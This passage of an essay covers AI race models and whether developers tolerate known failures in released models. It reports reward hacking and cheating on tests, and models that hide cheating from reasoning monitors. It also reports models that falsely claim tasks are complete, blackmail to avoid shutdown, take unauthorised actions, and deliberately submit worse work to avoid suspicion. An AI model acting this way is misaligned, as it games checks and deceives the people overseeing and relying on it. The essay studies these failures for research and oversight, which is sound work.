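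Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a model of a race between two states, so that a small lead improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that the race is close, which tempts both to cut corners, or that the gap is wide, which lets them relax. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Not knowing a rival's capability can also be dangerous, as it was in the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

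The result changes further when developers can watch each other and react. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms each decide when to stop advancing for good, and advancing risks ending both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. The race always ends by a definite point if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

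Whether a firm stops also depends on how much it trusts its rival. If each firm thinks the other would probably never stop, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can even discourage firms from stopping first, because a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see.

A later paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, and danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective risk of disaster, a single number summarising the danger of racing:

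- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves to match safety research.
- In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

In this middle range, which is (1 − g)β wide, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. The width depends on β because the range comes from the damage a rival's progress does. In one worked example, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, then resumes racing, gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, so it keeps racing. The leader would slow down if the rival would respond by pacing as well.

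Secrecy makes pacing harder here, in contrast to Armstrong and colleagues' result. When firms hide their newest models for a while before release, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others react. The difference between the results seems to come mostly from whether firms choose once or repeatedly. A team making a one-off choice can use information to judge how close the race is, while firms in a long race can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating.

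This only partly supports the visible-but-tolerated view. Self-interested firms tolerate risk while it looks small, as pessimists expect, but they can stop without government intervention once it looks large. Pessimists therefore must explain why the risk would keep looking small, or why firms would get stuck in the middle range.

### More rivals, and a worse catastrophe

The finding that more competitors mean more danger has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human mental work) has become a bad bet. A catastrophe caused by a rival would ruin a firm even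 if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms but raises it when there are many.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate two reasons why labs race. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, like the developer that counts b and ignores the rest of nb. Each also fears losing the commercial prize, which is part of c in the example. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the prize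 first closes over 90 percent of the gap between those two risks. Averaged over both orders of removing the two reasons, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. Still, it suggests that policies aimed only at shared danger may miss the larger motive. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because a lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

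States may weigh the dangers of racing differently from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It lets the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the gain from winning, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues had ruled out. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it little, especially when they are nearly level. In between, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

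*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which the shared catastrophe has no effect on each racer's decision. This makes sense if ruin is equally likely and equally bad whoever gets there first, but not if holding back makes ruin less likely, as it does for Roussel and colleagues. The disagreement is thus largely about whether one country's restraint reduces the risk. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of catastrophe is rising, but much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments would give up. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

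All of these models assume that people calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how volunteers behaved when paired in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind.

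The researchers looked for those last patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so they need independent confirmation. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, which makes the experiment a poor test of how people treat a shared danger. But it also means that players took large risks even when they would suffer the setback themselves.

### Could safety win customers?

The opposing case begins with p. Companies can make safety more visible and teach customers to ask for it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write that in most industries, customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay less for the unsafe ones or refuse to buy them. A bad accident also damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid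 these consequences.

Anthropic's "race to the top" is a more ambitious version. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a safety-conscious company to build the most powerful AI first and so set the norms for everyone else. If it succeeds, rivals can no longer say that safety and commercial success are incompatible. Customers start to expect the safer product, and a company without one loses sales. In the example, p rises from 1 to 7 and each developer fixes the failure out of self-interest.

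There is some evidence that competition can push developers to fix failures. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic had risen to the top of Apple's download charts after standing up to the Pentagon. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes customers complaining about untrustworthy models and a chief executive promising on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that day. Once one company has a fix, its competitors have to find one quickly too.

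In these cases, however, customers could see what they were getting. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system, any more than airline passengers can judge the software that flies the plane. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that some business models may create less demand for safety than others. *Don't rely on a race to the top* adds an "adoption problem": every relevant developer has to adopt good enough practices, and pressure to improve does not guarantee that they will. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Such a delay may be tolerable when the risk is a faulty chatbot, but much less so if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

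Speed may also matter less than the racing models assume. Askell and colleagues note that companies often do better by entering a market late, when they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their own analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long while rivals experiment. Besides profit, employees and executives care whether their products hurt people, and Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about money can help make that true.

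Even where the market fails, companies may be able to cooperate. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the table above: companies gain more from all making the fix (the 3), lose less by making it alone (the −5), gain less by leaving it to others (the 8), and suffer more if nobody makes it (the 0). They propose joint safety research, which would lower everyone's costs, and more outside oversight, which would make cheating easier to spot. They also suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

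One careful company may have some effect on its rivals even without an agreement. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads the others to slow down as well. In Gan's model, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. Neither model supports the simplest pessimist story, in which rivals fully offset one company's caution. But companies will compete to be safer only if customers, auditors or regulators can see the failure, and the harms that worry pessimists most are the hardest to show a customer.

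### How much would developers spend on alignment?

In December 2022 Christiano predicted that alignment would take 5 to 50 percent of total investment in AI, depending on how severe the risks looked. Companies that ignored everything their customers could not see would probably spend far less. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture expected 1 to 5 percent, but he worried more that the money would not buy useful research. He also thought that after a small accident it would be hard to tell alignment spending from public relations spending.

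Nearly four years later, it is still hard to say who was right. A developer that trains a coding model to stop faking test results is both improving its product and doing alignment work, and the total amount of alignment work depends heavily on how much of this overlap is counted. The 5 percent of computing power that safety research gets in Gan's model is an assumption, and it falls exactly where the two men's ranges meet.

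The share of resources spent on safety may matter less than the speed of development. In Gan's model, making every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent under the common rule. This partly reflects another assumption, that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times the learning. If that is roughly right, Christiano could be correct about safety spending and developers could still be moving far too fast. Christiano also predicted that concern about risk would delay AI development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. The common rule in Gan's model adds a delay of more than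 four years.

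## When do repeated small fixes solve the problem, and when do they postpone it?

How much safety a developer gets for its money depends on the kind of fix, and the cheapest is usually a patch. Software companies have patched their products for decades, and much of their software has become more reliable as a result. If AI is similar, the fourth step of the pessimists' argument fails, and competitive pressure leads to a few bad years instead of a catastrophe.

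### Three degrees of hackability

Whether AI is similar depends on its hackability, Martin and Clarke's term for how far case-by-case fixes are enough. Each fix requires noticing the problem early and then finding a correction that works.

In one of three cases that Martin and Clarke distinguished in 2021, hackability is high, and developers can make their systems safe by correcting them as they go along, however capable the systems become.

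If hackability is very low, patches fail even on weak systems. Martin and Clarke thought this might still end fairly well, because small and medium-sized accidents that nobody could fix would keep happening, and with luck people would slow down until someone found a real solution.

They considered the middle case more dangerous. In this case, patches make each specific problem go away in weaker systems. People gain confidence, so they deploy more systems and let them make more decisions. As the systems become more capable, patches stop working, and by then people depend heavily on the systems that fail.

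Patches might stop working because people can no longer tell whether they have worked, as happens in Christiano's 2021 story. Martin and Clarke describe another possibility, in which each country's military AI works as its operators intend but is bad at predicting what other countries' systems will do. This flaw leads to arms races and finally to wars, and testing each system by itself would not have revealed it.

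Martin and Clarke thought that, without a breakthrough, the usual way of training AI was heading for the middle case, because it rewards results that look good to people. But they allowed that, with some luck, the training methods that are easiest to correct might also produce the most useful AI, and then companies would adopt them anyway.

Hackability doesn't settle the outcome by itself. Failures that nobody can patch protect people only if people respond by stopping, and competition may keep them from stopping:

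| Hackability | Weak competitive pressure | Strong competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| High | Developers patch their systems until they are safe | The same, but later and after more accidents |
| Intermediate | Developers have time to look for deeper causes, if something prompts them to | Developers patch, expand, and run into failures they cannot patch |
| Very low | Accidents continue until people stop | Accidents get worse and people carry on |

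In the intermediate case, competent patching can prevent small accidents that might otherwise persuade people to look for a deeper fix. Martin and Clarke expected competent early responses to delay disaster until AI systems were more powerful and had had more time to develop dangerous aims. They expected clumsy responses to cause a series of worsening disasters, which might at least lead to an international ban.

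Clumsy AI can still be dangerous, even if its failures are easy to fix. Martin and Clarke imagined a world in which an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies and autonomous weapons attack cities. Alignment might be easy to patch in that world, but the early damage is so great that nobody gets round to it.

### Fewer reports, more faults

Successful patching can mislead the people who do it. Suppose an AI product makes 100 mistakes a month. Users notice and report 80 of them, but the other 20 look like good work, so nobody reports them.

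The developer's patches remove 90 percent of the 80 noticeable faults, leaving 8 of those and all 20 of the others. Reports have therefore fallen by 90 percent, while total faults have fallen by 72 percent, from 100 to 28. The improvement is real but smaller than it appears to the developer.

Now suppose the product's success leads people to use it ten times as much. Reports return to their original 80 a month, but there are now 280 actual faults, 200 of which look like good work.

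The trouble starts well before use has grown tenfold. True faults are back at 100 once use has grown about 3.6 times. From then until use has grown tenfold, the product makes more mistakes than it ever did before the patches, while complaints stay below their old level. If patches remove a share r of the noticeable faults, true faults regain their old level when use has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8r), and reports when it has grown by 1/(1 − r). Better patching therefore makes the misleading period longer:

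| Noticeable faults removed | Growth that brings true faults back to 100 | Growth that brings reports back to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 100 times |

At any given level of use, better patching still means fewer faults. It does harm only if the developer uses complaints to judge how far it can safely expand. If the developer expanded until reports were back at 80 a month, it would have 120 true faults a month after removing half of the noticeable ones, but 2,080 after removing 99 percent.

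Few companies would grow a hundredfold just because complaints were low. The example also counts every fault equally, though the unnoticed ones may be trivial, and it assumes that patches have no effect on them. A developer could check for unnoticed faults by asking experts to examine a random sample of the product's work, including work that nobody complained about. Police inspectors in England and Wales did something similar when they audited crime records. Such audits are slow and expensive, and for some kinds of work even the experts would disagree.

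### Safe enough to sell

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) warns governments and charities that fund alignment research about a "false sense of security". In the simplest case, people think a fix has worked when it hasn't. For example, a robot that researchers trained to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Companies may also do safety work mainly for appearances, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much danger remains.

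A more awkward case is a fix that works only on today's AI. Guest and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned when it came out in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have made it better behaved by training it on human feedback, an existing technique. Guest and colleagues suggest the world may be better off because Microsoft failed to do so. The technique might not have worked on more capable systems, and a well-behaved Bing could have reassured people about those systems too. Instead, the chatbot did little harm and made many more people aware of the problem.

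In these cases people misjudge the danger. Guest and colleagues describe another problem, the "dangerous valley", that can arise even when the developer knows exactly how dangerous its product is. A system in the valley is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it, but too dangerous for the release to benefit society.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release is worth 10 to the developer and another 10 to its customers, while a serious accident would cost the developer 20 and everyone else 80. The developer expects to gain if the chance of an accident is below 50 percent, but society as a whole expects to gain only if it is below 20 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, the developer doesn't release the product, and it harms nobody. If patches lower the chance to 30 percent, the developer expects to gain 10 − 6 = 4 and releases the product, but society expects to lose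 10, so halving the risk has made society worse off. If more patches lower the chance to 10 percent, society expects to gain 10.

The valley exists because other people bear most of the damage. If the law made the developer bear 50 of the damage instead of 20, the developer would release the product only when the risk was below 20 percent, and the valley would disappear. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, so that a regulator can block a release, and protecting powerful models from theft, so that reckless people cannot release them. They still regard alignment research as extremely valuable. They advise public funders to pay for work that reduces large-scale risks, because companies already have a strong incentive to make their products more useful.

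### When a patch hides the evidence

The example also assumed that patching a fault removes it. The patch might instead turn it into a fault that nobody notices, and Google published measurements of something like this in 2026.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to cheat often mentions it there. Developers can therefore catch a lot of reward hacking by reading the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model could then lose fewer points by not writing about its cheating, without cheating any less.

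According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related terms appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning by the end of the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The 61 percent fall was in suspicious words, not in hacks, so anyone who judged the run by those words alone would have seen a great success. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the amount of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the hacks it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while those it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46.

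Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since hacks can become more common in training because they earn rewards. The figures also don't show that the model was trying to hide anything, because a penalty on certain words makes them rarer whether or not the model has that aim. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect in a commercial product could be larger or smaller.

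Dragan and Popa give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google had noticed a bad patch and could avoid it, as an optimist would expect. But developers don't always know how far they can rely on a model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

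In the example, suppose that 12 of the 72 faults the developer thought it had removed had only stopped being reported. Reports would still fall from 80 to 8, but 40 true faults would remain instead of 28, and tenfold growth would raise that number to 400.

### Slopolis and Hackistan

A company that sells AI to programmers has good reason to stop it from faking test results. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 article from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asks how far this commercial motive extends.

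Greenblatt found that AI models often oversell their work and play down its problems, especially on difficult tasks, and suspects that training is the main cause. When graders cannot easily tell good work from bad, they reward work that looks good. Customers dislike the results, and so do AI companies, which use the same models for their own research. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to be fairly quick to fix the failures that are easy to notice and measure.

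But some work is very hard to check because experts disagree about it, no program can score it, and judging an answer may take nearly as much effort as producing one. Customers may not notice failures, and the company has no good way to measure whether a fix has helped. Greenblatt isn't sure, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will solve the problem for this kind of work.

Research on AI safety includes a lot of this hard-to-check work. Greenblatt expects that people, probably in a hurry, will hand AI systems most of it, including the question of how to align systems far more capable than humans. Commercial pressure might then lead companies to repair the AI that writes software while leaving faults in the AI that is supposed to find the deeper fix.

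A great deal depends on how companies go about the repair. Greenblatt considers four routes:

- Companies collect better training data for commercially important tasks that are reasonably easy to check. Hard-to-check safety research may gain little from this.
- They concentrate their own AI research on goals that are easy to measure, and train models to be extremely good at reaching them. This does nothing for hard-to-check safety work.
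- They find better ways to supervise AI on tasks where people mostly agree about what good work looks like. Some safety research benefits, but not enough for people to leave the whole job to AI.
- They find general methods that make good behaviour spread from tasks they can grade to tasks they can't. This would probably solve most or all of the problem, unless the models are scheming, which means behaving well in order to gain power later.

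Commercial fixes could also favour the wrong models. Companies keep the training methods that produce well-behaved products, but some of those methods may produce models that still game their training while behaving well in front of customers, as a scheming model would. Companies may also start training models on real customers' work to make them less sloppy. Greenblatt worries that this could give a model the goal of keeping its shortcuts from ever being discovered, not just of getting them past the current grader.

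Greenblatt invents several places to describe where this might lead. In Hackistan, AI systems cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways, and people can often detect the cheating afterwards but cannot get rid of it. In Slopolis, even very capable AI systems produce poor work that looks good in fields where nobody can easily check it, and the systems may not recognize that it is poor. In Lurkville, AI systems are scheming but nobody has caught them, so it looks just like Easyland, where training has worked.

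At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt thought the world might be heading for Hackistan. By April 2026, Slopolis looked more likely, at least around the time when AI takes over AI research. This is partly good news, because it means developers have made some progress against blatant cheating. But Hackistan fits the visible-but-tolerated view better, since everyone there can see what is wrong. Greenblatt thinks that people in Slopolis could notice the problem too, but that AI companies would be biased against noticing it. If their managers sincerely believed the work was good, they would be mistaken rather than tolerating a problem they knew about.

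Greenblatt may also underrate the market for work that is hard to check. Companies already pay lawyers, consultants and scientists whose work they cannot fully judge, and an AI firm that earned its clients' trust could make a lot of money. Clients would learn something about the quality of the advice from its results, although for some safety research those results might come too late. Greenblatt accepts that commercial incentives "might help a bunch", but thinks companies may fail to fix these problems even when doing so would be profitable.

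### Fixing causes as well as symptoms

Optimists can reply that general methods would remove causes as well as symptoms. Many different failures may come from a few bad habits, and training that removes a habit would also prevent failures that nobody has reported yet. If a fix removed 90 percent of all the faults in the example, noticed or not, 10 would remain. Use could then grow tenfold before the total returned to 100. Reports would by then be back at 80, so they would again be a fair guide to the real number.

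Some evidence suggests that separate failures can share causes. In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during several security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these actions to poor operational security and two habits of the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If Anthropic is right, weakening those two habits should do more good than adding a separate rule for each incident. However, Anthropic had already described both habits in documents about earlier models, so recognising them had not been enough to remove them.

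Researchers are also trying to work out where such habits come from. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to let developers change those pressures instead of punishing each result, though finding the causes doesn't yet give developers a way to remove them.

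Some bad habits may also be avoidable. Apollo and OpenAI found that one model increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open and unusually well-documented model, and did not find the effect. This was a single replication, done during a training course, but it is evidence against the idea that scoring a model's work always trains it to pursue the score.

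The best evidence for the optimists comes from an outside test published in December 2026. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran leading models through 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

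At least two companies have found ways to make reward hacking rare on a test they did not write, which is evidence against the view that current training makes it unavoidable. Their results also make it easier to identify developers who tolerate the problem, since a developer whose model cheats in most runs can no longer say that nobody knows how to do better.

The results are weaker evidence about whether the leading companies have removed the cause. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in those companies' models, where controlled study is impractical, as Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. To give each model a percentage, Gray Swan also needed scenarios in which it could tell cheating from honest work. Greenblatt's argument implies low scores for failures that are easy to check,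 so a low score on those scenarios doesn't show whether the companies have fixed the failures that are hard to check.

Researchers also keep finding new kinds of failure. In experiments in 2025, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. New failures may be appearing as developers patch old ones, or researchers may be finding more because they are looking harder.

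Test results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 show how hard it is to tell whether a problem has been solved or only patched well. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another set of tests, in which the model cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the test environments it hardly cheated. peralice then took a task on which it did cheat and added one line to the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line had barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 percent to 53 percent.

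Some of the improvement may therefore come from a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. These results are tentative, since peralice spent only a couple of days on them, but they include a good example of a fault that looks like honest work. The automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. At first peralice suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations seemed so honest, but a closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those in the explanations.

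## Which known failures have AI companies released in their models?

When a developer releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in testing. Outsiders also run their own tests. We can use both to roughly check, case by case, whether a developer knew about a failure at release, could have reduced it by making some sacrifice, and left it in place.

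### o3 and its grader

The cheating that METR found in OpenAI's o3 in 2025 is an early and well-documented case. METR published its findings after o3 was on sale, so they do not show what OpenAI knew beforehand. No remedy was obvious, since asking o3 not to cheat made little difference and other companies' models also cheated. OpenAI could have made its training tests harder to exploit, but outsiders cannot tell how much of this it had already done.

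A later study of the same training run suggests why the problem was hard to fix. A model that pursues high scores and a model that tries to do the job well behave identically as long as good work gets high scores. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They generated thousands of fake documents, such as company memos and news articles, saying that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. One style choice was between single and double quotation marks, which doesn't affect how the code runs. If each copy uses whichever marks it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader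 rather than the users.

Simply telling the model what the grader wanted would have been less reliable, because some models recognised such statements as a test and gave the answer they thought would look good. The researchers also tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In nearly every comparison, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

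They then applied the method to four stages of o3's training. At later stages, the model more often followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend toward following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

The most worrying result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise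 about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, which suggests it already assumed the grader rewarded finished tasks.

These versions of o3 had no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so they are weak evidence about the version customers used. The effect may not be general, since the replication on Olmo 3 did not find it. But the failure has no established fix, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward does nothing that training would penalise.

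By 2026, some warnings came before release. Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in advance and found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, presumably knowing METR's results. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have done much about the cheating at that point. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in under 1 percent of runs in Gray Swan's test in December, so OpenAI had learned how to reduce cheating by the end of the year, but it may not have known how when it released Sol.

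### A heavy user's complaints

Greenblatt's article for Redwood Research is mostly about two models Anthropic was already selling, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt gave them large, loosely specified jobs. Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported the job complete, often with a long list of what it had accomplished. It tended to skip the parts where a failure would have shown.

Greenblatt asked a model to convert a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old code for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the task was done.

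Opus 4.6 left less work unfinished but cheated more, although Greenblatt had also moved on to tasks that were more likely to prompt cheating. On some sets of very hard tasks, it cheated well over half the time. Once, several copies of the model worked on the same problem in parallel, and one got a much better score by cheating brazenly. The copy that merged their work didn't clearly flag the cheating, but recognised it at once when Greenblatt asked. Similarly, when Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't.

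Greenblatt suspects the models were doing something closer to motivated reasoning, and does not think they were deliberately sabotaging the work. Still, a human colleague who behaved like this would seem "pathologically dishonest".

This is one person's unusual experience. Greenblatt often leaves groups of AI agents running unattended on work that is hard to check and near the limit of what they can do. A programmer who works closely with the model on ordinary software would probably see much less of this. It was also often unclear whether a failure came from misalignment or lack of skill, since a model that doesn't mention a flaw may not have noticed it. The quick admissions are some evidence that lack of skill is not the whole explanation, because a model that spots the flaw as soon as someone asks was able to see it.

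Greenblatt found a way to reduce the problem, using checklists, separate AI reviewers and a rule that the model could not stop until it had declared the checklist complete. Measures like these resolved about 80 percent of one problem and about half of another. But they also made the work slower and more bloated and took human judgement to set up, and Opus 4.5 sometimes falsely declared the checklist complete.

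It is harder to say whether Anthropic knew. Greenblatt found both models much worse than their system cards led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual workload and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures. He adds that commercial incentives to understate problems may also have contributed.

Anthropic's tests could miss this kind of failure. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored close to the maximum for honesty on a set of more than 100 coding tasks. In June 2026 the company published results from a different test, which measured how honestly models summarise code. Sonnet 4.6 was dishonest 65.2 percent of the time on that test, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). A company that relied on the first test could sincerely have believed that its models were honest.

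### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic has repeated one test on several models, which allows a comparison across generations. It gives a model coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, once without comment and once with an instruction not to hack. These are the rates of hacking:

| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
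| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 come from the website All Things How. Greenblatt cites the 20 percent figure for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had not made generally available, and calls it similar to earlier models. The figure is right, but the comparison looks a little harsh because Opus 4.6 hacked almost twice as often under the same instruction.

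Still, every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per model and condition. If so, Opus 4.6 hacked 15 times and Mythos Preview 8 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic described the new rates as only "slightly lower". The drop from 15 hacks for Opus 4.6 to 5 for Opus 4.7 would be much harder to explain by chance.

Mythos Preview did better on a similar test of computer use. For example, Anthropic might ask the model to forward an email that does not exist. The model should go back to the user, but it can hack the task by making up an email and forwarding that. With a neutral prompt, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Opus 4.6.

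Opus 4.7's hacking meets all three tests for tolerance. Anthropic had measured the hacking, knew that an instruction would remove nearly three quarters of it, and released a model that hacked as often as its predecessor without that instruction. The instruction would probably reduce the model's initiative, because a model that must not improvise will stop and ask more often. Customers can add the instruction themselves, which makes the failure less serious, though many will not know that they need it. The failure counts as tolerated only because models had improved enough for such an instruction to work. Telling o3 not to cheat had hardly helped, so companies in 2025 had no similarly easy remedy to leave unused.

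Some failures never reached customers. When asked to find security holes in software, earlier versions of Mythos Preview very occasionally added holes themselves and reported them as discoveries. Anthropic saw no clear instance of this in the final version. But the failures that remain may become subtler. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own testing in which a Mythos model saw answers it was not supposed to see and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

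### What Anthropic knew about Fable 5.1

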